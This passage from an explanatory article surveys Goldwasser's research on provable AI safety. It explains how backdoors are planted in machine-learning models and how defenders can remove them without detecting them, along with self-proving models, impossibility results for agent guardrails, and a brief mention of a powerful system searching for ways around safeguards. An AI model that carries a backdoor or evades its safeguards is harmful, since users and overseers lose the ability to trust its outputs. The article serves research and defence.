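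The proof starts from the fact that a backdoor needs a rule for deciding which inputs trigger it. If the rule enters training only through labeled examples, the model has to learn it from them. The training procedure is then an efficient method for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

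Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a close relative of the learning with errors problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because Snoogle's backdoor doesn't depend on mislabeled data. Kaneko's defender also starts with a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor and others that don't, but a bank that has never seen an altered application has no examples that trigger it.

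### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues looked for a way to treat models that would work like handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They borrowed the analogy from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper.

They found it in a technique from the 1980s for using unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. A user who wants 37 + 45 can avoid asking for it directly:

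1. Pick a random number, say 81.
2. Ask the program for 37 + 81, which is 18 modulo 100.
3. Ask it for 45 − 81, which is 64 modulo 100.
4. Ask it for 18 + 64, which is 82, the right answer.

All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), which is worse than asking once. But if the program is wrong about 37 + 45, asking the same question again will never help. The user can instead repeat the four steps with new random numbers and take the most common result. The chance of error soon becomes tiny, and the user never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

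Goldwasser's 1982 encryption proof with Micali used the same trick, turning one number into many random ones to classify it. But an attacker doesn't scatter errors at random, so the defense for machine learning has to choose its queries more carefully. Each query, taken alone, must look like an ordinary input from the population. Since the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, most of its answers will be right.

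Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model return 0 for the input 10. The defender splits 10 into 4 and 6, gets 12 and 18 from the model, and adds them to get 30. Another split, 13 and −3, gives 39 − 9 = 30. The defender repeats this many times and combines the results so that a few wildly wrong ones can't distort the answer. The paper extends the method to inputs with many numbers and to polynomials, whose value at one point can be calculated from their values at enough others. For both kinds of function, the defender repairs one prediction at a time.

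Some yes-or-no functions, such as small decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, are dominated by a few parity checks. For these functions, the defender can build an entire clean model by querying the suspect model to find which parity checks matter most. How much each check matters is an average over all inputs, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs can hardly change it.

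In each case the defender only needs to query the model and doesn't have to trust the trainer. But the defender must assume that the correct answers are close to a function of one of these kinds. Few people would expect that of loan defaults or tax fraud, let alone language. Goldwasser and her colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

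Their approach does fix a weakness of adding noise, another method that queries the model several times. The noisy queries are close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighborhood without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Their approach spreads its queries across the population, which makes the answers much harder to corrupt.

### Models that prove their answers

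A student who asks a language model an algebra question may know that it gets 90 percent of such questions right, but not whether this particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training the model to prove to a fixed checking procedure, written by people, that each answer is correct. For any question and any model, the procedure must accept a wrong answer with at most a tiny probability s. A model is β-self-proving if the procedure accepts its answers to typical questions with probability at least β. Such a model answers those questions correctly with probability at least β − s. The guarantee against wrong answers comes entirely from the checking procedure, so it holds even if someone malicious trained the model.

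They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of multipliers 1 and −1. The procedure checks that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53) and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both numbers also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. An answer of 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212, and an answer of 1 would fail because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. For this task, s is zero.

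In transcript learning, the simplest of their training methods, they train the model on many questions with correct answers and accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the procedure accepts. This needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so they first trained the model with transcript learning. They also tried adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the answer, to the example proofs.

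The model was tiny by current standards, with 6.3 million parameters, and the questions used numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

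Learning to prove an answer was much harder than learning to give it. After plain transcript learning, the model got nearly 99 percent of questions right but could prove its answer for only about 60 percent. Training with intermediate steps closed most of the gap. Those runs took about 75 minutes each, while the verifier-feedback run took more than a month on similar hardware. The model also proved answers that take more steps than its training examples showed, so it wasn't simply copying out Euclid's algorithm.

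The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, AI developers were widely using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a language model's answers during training. Amit and colleagues describe this as an implementation of their verifier-feedback method. The training loop is very similar, but developers often check answers against a key they already have. This can make a model more accurate, but it doesn't give a later user, who has no key, any proof that a new answer is right.

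Self-proving models also need a checking procedure for each task and a separately trained model for each procedure. The procedure for greatest common divisors is easy to write, but an ordinary program could compute the answer anyway. The approach would be more valuable for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. It doesn't apply directly when the right answer depends on human judgment, as it does for many questions people ask AI systems. Goldwasser's former student Yael Tauman Kalai and two colleagues worked on this problem in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). They point out that earlier interactive proofs with a single prover fail when a computation relies on human judgments or web searches. They constructed proofs that work if the final result would stay the same when a small fraction of those judgments or search results were wrong.

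## What does she say about AI safety, and what is she building?

Goldwasser wants AI systems to come with provable guarantees, because she expects people to attack them. RESI, which she, Vaikuntanathan and Kalai announced on August 24, 2026, aims to define safety properties for future AI and find designs guaranteed to have them. So far it has presented plans rather than results. The institute argues that AI safety can develop as cryptography did, but AI has less precise goals and far more complicated systems.

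### Her public statements

In July 2025, seven years after she urged cryptographers to work on safe machine learning, Goldwasser joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). The fund had over £15 million, according to the UK government's press release of July 30, 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It has since grown to over £27 million, with money from governments, charities and AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

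The UK AI Security Institute, which leads the project, published a short statement from her on the project's website. She wrote that solutions are needed to ensure that AI "works for us and not against us". She called approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment "absolutely fundamental", since AI is an attractive target for attackers. Her endorsement of this research doesn't imply that anyone has such guarantees yet. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who also advises the project, supported provable guarantees for a different reason. She wrote that a solution must withstand optimization pressure, such as when a powerful system searches for any way around a safeguard.

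*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which Goldwasser co-wrote, concludes that filters placed around a language model cannot by themselves make it safe.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. RESI aims to make it safe by design, through "breakthroughs comparable to foundational cryptographic primitives". Cryptographic primitives are basic tools such as digital signatures. Adam Tauman Kalai, who works on AI safety and ethics, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute with the two cryptographers.

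The institute plans to define safety goals precisely, work out which are achievable under stated assumptions, and test promising designs in real systems. It also plans to study composition, meaning whether guarantees still hold when designers combine several parts. Combining parts often breaks these guarantees. In the zero-knowledge proof about square roots, for example, each of the prover's two possible answers is safe alone, but together they reveal the secret. An AI system that combines models, software tools and human supervisors could fail in a similar way even if each part is safe alone.

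RESI had not chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups when it published its plans. It listed some possible directions:

- verification and delegation, which includes checking work done by a more powerful system
- modular architectures, in which designers build an AI system from separate parts
- incentives and strategic behavior
- cryptographic mechanisms for AI safety
- legal mechanisms for superintelligence

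Goldwasser has worked on delegation since her 2008 paper with Yael Tauman Kalai and Rothblum, so this direction builds on existing theory. RESI intends to bring in legal and economics researchers for the questions in their fields.

The institute also plans to use AI agents throughout its research, to suggest ideas, look for flaws in definitions, write and check proofs, and turn theory into experiments. The results on lattices that Anthropic found with AI make this plan realistic. But AI may help less with definitions than with proofs, because a proof-checking program can confirm that a design satisfies a definition of safety, but not that the definition captures what people meant by "safe".

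There is little public information about the institute's funding or the size of its budget. The Edward Charles Foundation hosts it, and RESI's page on a donation website names two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet.

Other researchers have started similar organizations. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments, argues that the AI companies' experimental work is unlikely to give confidence in a superintelligent system before they train it. It also admits that all of its research approaches could fail.

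### Why testing is not enough

RESI's central argument is that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent. If a model safely handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. A service with 100 million requests a day could still fail nearly 30,000 times a day. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for requests that cause failures instead of choosing them at random.

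Programmers have known about this problem for decades, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 notes on it. The symbols in the title come from logic. A Π₁ statement says that something holds in every case, such as "this program never deletes a file it shouldn't". One bad case refutes it, but no finite number of good cases proves it if there are infinitely many to check. A Σ₁ statement says that an example exists, and finding one settles it. "This claim has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, so finding a proof settles it, and that single finite text covers every case, which testing can't do.

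According to RESI, early cryptographers were stuck in a cycle of breaking ciphers and patching them. They escaped by defining security precisely and then inventing schemes that met the definitions under explicit assumptions. For example, the definition of semantic security was enough to rule out every deterministic public-key system, without anyone having to break each one.

A security proof covers only the attacks that its definition of security allows for. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The usual definitions didn't account for attackers who could measure time, so systems with correct proofs were still vulnerable, and programmers had to patch them. Definitions and proofs greatly reduced breaking and patching in cryptography, but did not end it.

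### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Goldwasser and Micali required that the eavesdropper learn nothing, so they never had to decide which leaks would be harmful. This is possible because the receiver has a secret key and the eavesdropper doesn't. An AI model that answers questions from the public usually has no such way to separate the people it should help from those it shouldn't. For example, explaining a common door lock's weak points helps its owner choose a better lock, but it also helps a burglar.

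In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem as a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. The defender and attacker have limited computing power or information, while the AI is less constrained. They proved that there is a fundamental trade-off in giving public advice that helps the defender. This makes it difficult to guarantee that an AI is both helpful and harmless. RESI wants results of this kind, which replace a vague conflict between two goals with a theorem about when they conflict.

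Even a perfect proof that a system meets its goal doesn't show that the goal was the right one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two separate research problems: defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified. Defining the goal was hard in cryptography, but a few definitions now cover most encryption. A medical adviser, a trading program and a household robot might each need a different definition of harm, and people may disagree about all three.

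Large language models are also much bigger than cryptographic schemes. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme takes a few lines of arithmetic, and its proof follows what happens when one number in the ciphertext changes. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and no one knows what most of them do. The modular architectures that interest RESI may be a way around this, because designers could try to prove something about a small part that limits what the large model can do.

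In *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes another way around it, called vericoding. A neural network writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people run the program instead of the network. At the time of his talk, this succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27 percent in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Nobody needs to understand the network, since a checker examines only its output. Self-proving models have the same advantage. Both methods need a precise specification, which is available for a sorting program but not for good advice about a divorce.

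Some critics argue that no general method can verify safety. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail, a program that sits between an AI agent and a computer and decides which of the agent's programs may run. The paper proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one if "dangerous" depends on what a program does and applies to some programs but not others. Such an algorithm could determine whether any given program has the dangerous behavior, which computability theory shows is impossible. A finite list of banned programs also fails, because anyone can add useless steps to a dangerous program and get a new one that isn't on the list. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues for a related limit on approving programs by fixed rules.

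These arguments concern automatic safety checks in general, not Goldwasser's work or RESI's plans in particular, and they weaken the case for safety by design less than their titles suggest. They rule out a check that is right about every possible program, but still allow a cautious check that blocks some harmless programs, or a designer who builds only programs that are easy to check. The Linux operating system uses a cautious check on small programs that users add to its core, and rejects any program it can't show to be safe, even if it is harmless. Cryptographers also have no general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary cipher is secure, but they prove things about ciphers they designed with a proof in mind.

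It is unclear how much usefulness designers would have to give up to make an AI system easy to check. A cipher can be easy to analyze and still do everything it needs to do. Nobody has shown that this is also true of an AI system that can run a company's software or carry out scientific research. If the easily checked version is much weaker, companies will be tempted to use the one that is harder to check. RESI replies that safety concerns already delay the release of the most advanced models, so companies would have a reason to adopt designs that offer more assurance without making a model less useful. That would be a strong incentive if such designs existed.

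### Time, and systems that do not exist yet

RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough. It argues that theoretical fields can advance quickly once the right people work on the right questions, and that AI tools will speed this up. It also expects definitions and impossibility results to improve current systems before any larger breakthrough, and thinks foundations will be hardest to build after a crisis has begun.

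The history of cryptography supports the first part of this answer better than the rest. Goldwasser and Micali published a definition, a scheme and a proof together in 1982. Zero-knowledge proofs followed three years later but took decades to reach everyday products. Much of that time went into making the proofs efficient enough to use, and AI tools might shorten this stage. But Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

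RESI also answers the objection that nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. It cites the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's "sciences of the artificial", which study both how existing things behave and what people could design. Cryptographers made progress by working out what is possible for any cipher, not just by studying the ciphers of their time.

Semantic security shows the strength and the limits of this reply. The definition covers every efficient attacker, including ones who use methods nobody had thought of in 1982. The threat from quantum computers forced cryptographers to look for new hard problems, but they could keep the same kind of definition. A good definition of AI safety might likewise outlast the models of 2026, even if assumptions about how those models work no longer hold.

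### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI began to challenge cryptography's assumptions in new ways. On November 30, Anthropic published its findings on lattice problems. AI companies had also privately disclosed other discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. On December 2, US cybersecurity authorities called for government and industry to work together more closely, though they did not see an immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

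Goldwasser responded in Fortune on December 4 that the mathematical foundations of digital security were not beginning to crumble. She pointed out that the new quantum attack would require enormous resources and that Anthropic's work had not improved the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography. The work also affected only certain structured lattices.

Structure makes lattice systems faster and their keys shorter. An unstructured system might need to store a table of a million random numbers, in 1,000 rows of 1,000. A structured one can store a single row and generate the others by shifting the numbers along and changing some signs. But an attacker may be able to exploit this pattern. The lattice-based encryption standard that the US government published in 2024 uses structured lattices. For systems that follow it, the safety of unstructured lattices is therefore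 only a fallback, and her reassurance depends on the other two points.

Other cryptographers can check the mathematics in the published results, but her reassurance about the private discoveries is harder for outsiders to assess because it relies on the authorities' judgment. Her stake in Duality, which Fortune disclosed, is more relevant to her general call for more cryptography than to her technical claims about the attack.

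She also sees the new AI tools as an opportunity for cryptographers to look for the fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system, then choose keys large enough to withstand better attacks. She thinks confidence should rest on whether systems can withstand scrutiny and adapt, "not on the absence of attacks." Because each cryptographic scheme rests on a stated assumption, cryptographers can quickly work out which systems a new attack affects. When someone finds a new way to make a language model misbehave, AI safety researchers usually have no comparable way to tell which other models share the flaw.

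Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure, in which researchers who find a threat to a system in use allow time to assess and fix it. She welcomed closer coordination on this between AI companies, national security agencies and cryptographers, but opposed slowing the research. She argued that open study and repeated attacks made modern cryptography strong, and that no country or small group of AI companies can keep mathematical discoveries to itself. If legitimate researchers slowed down, adversaries could still make similar discoveries.

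This argument is about research on ciphers, not how quickly companies should build more capable AI. It is persuasive where operators can replace a weakened cipher in time. Disclosure helps less with messages that an adversary has already intercepted and stored, because a new cipher can't protect copies encrypted with the old one.
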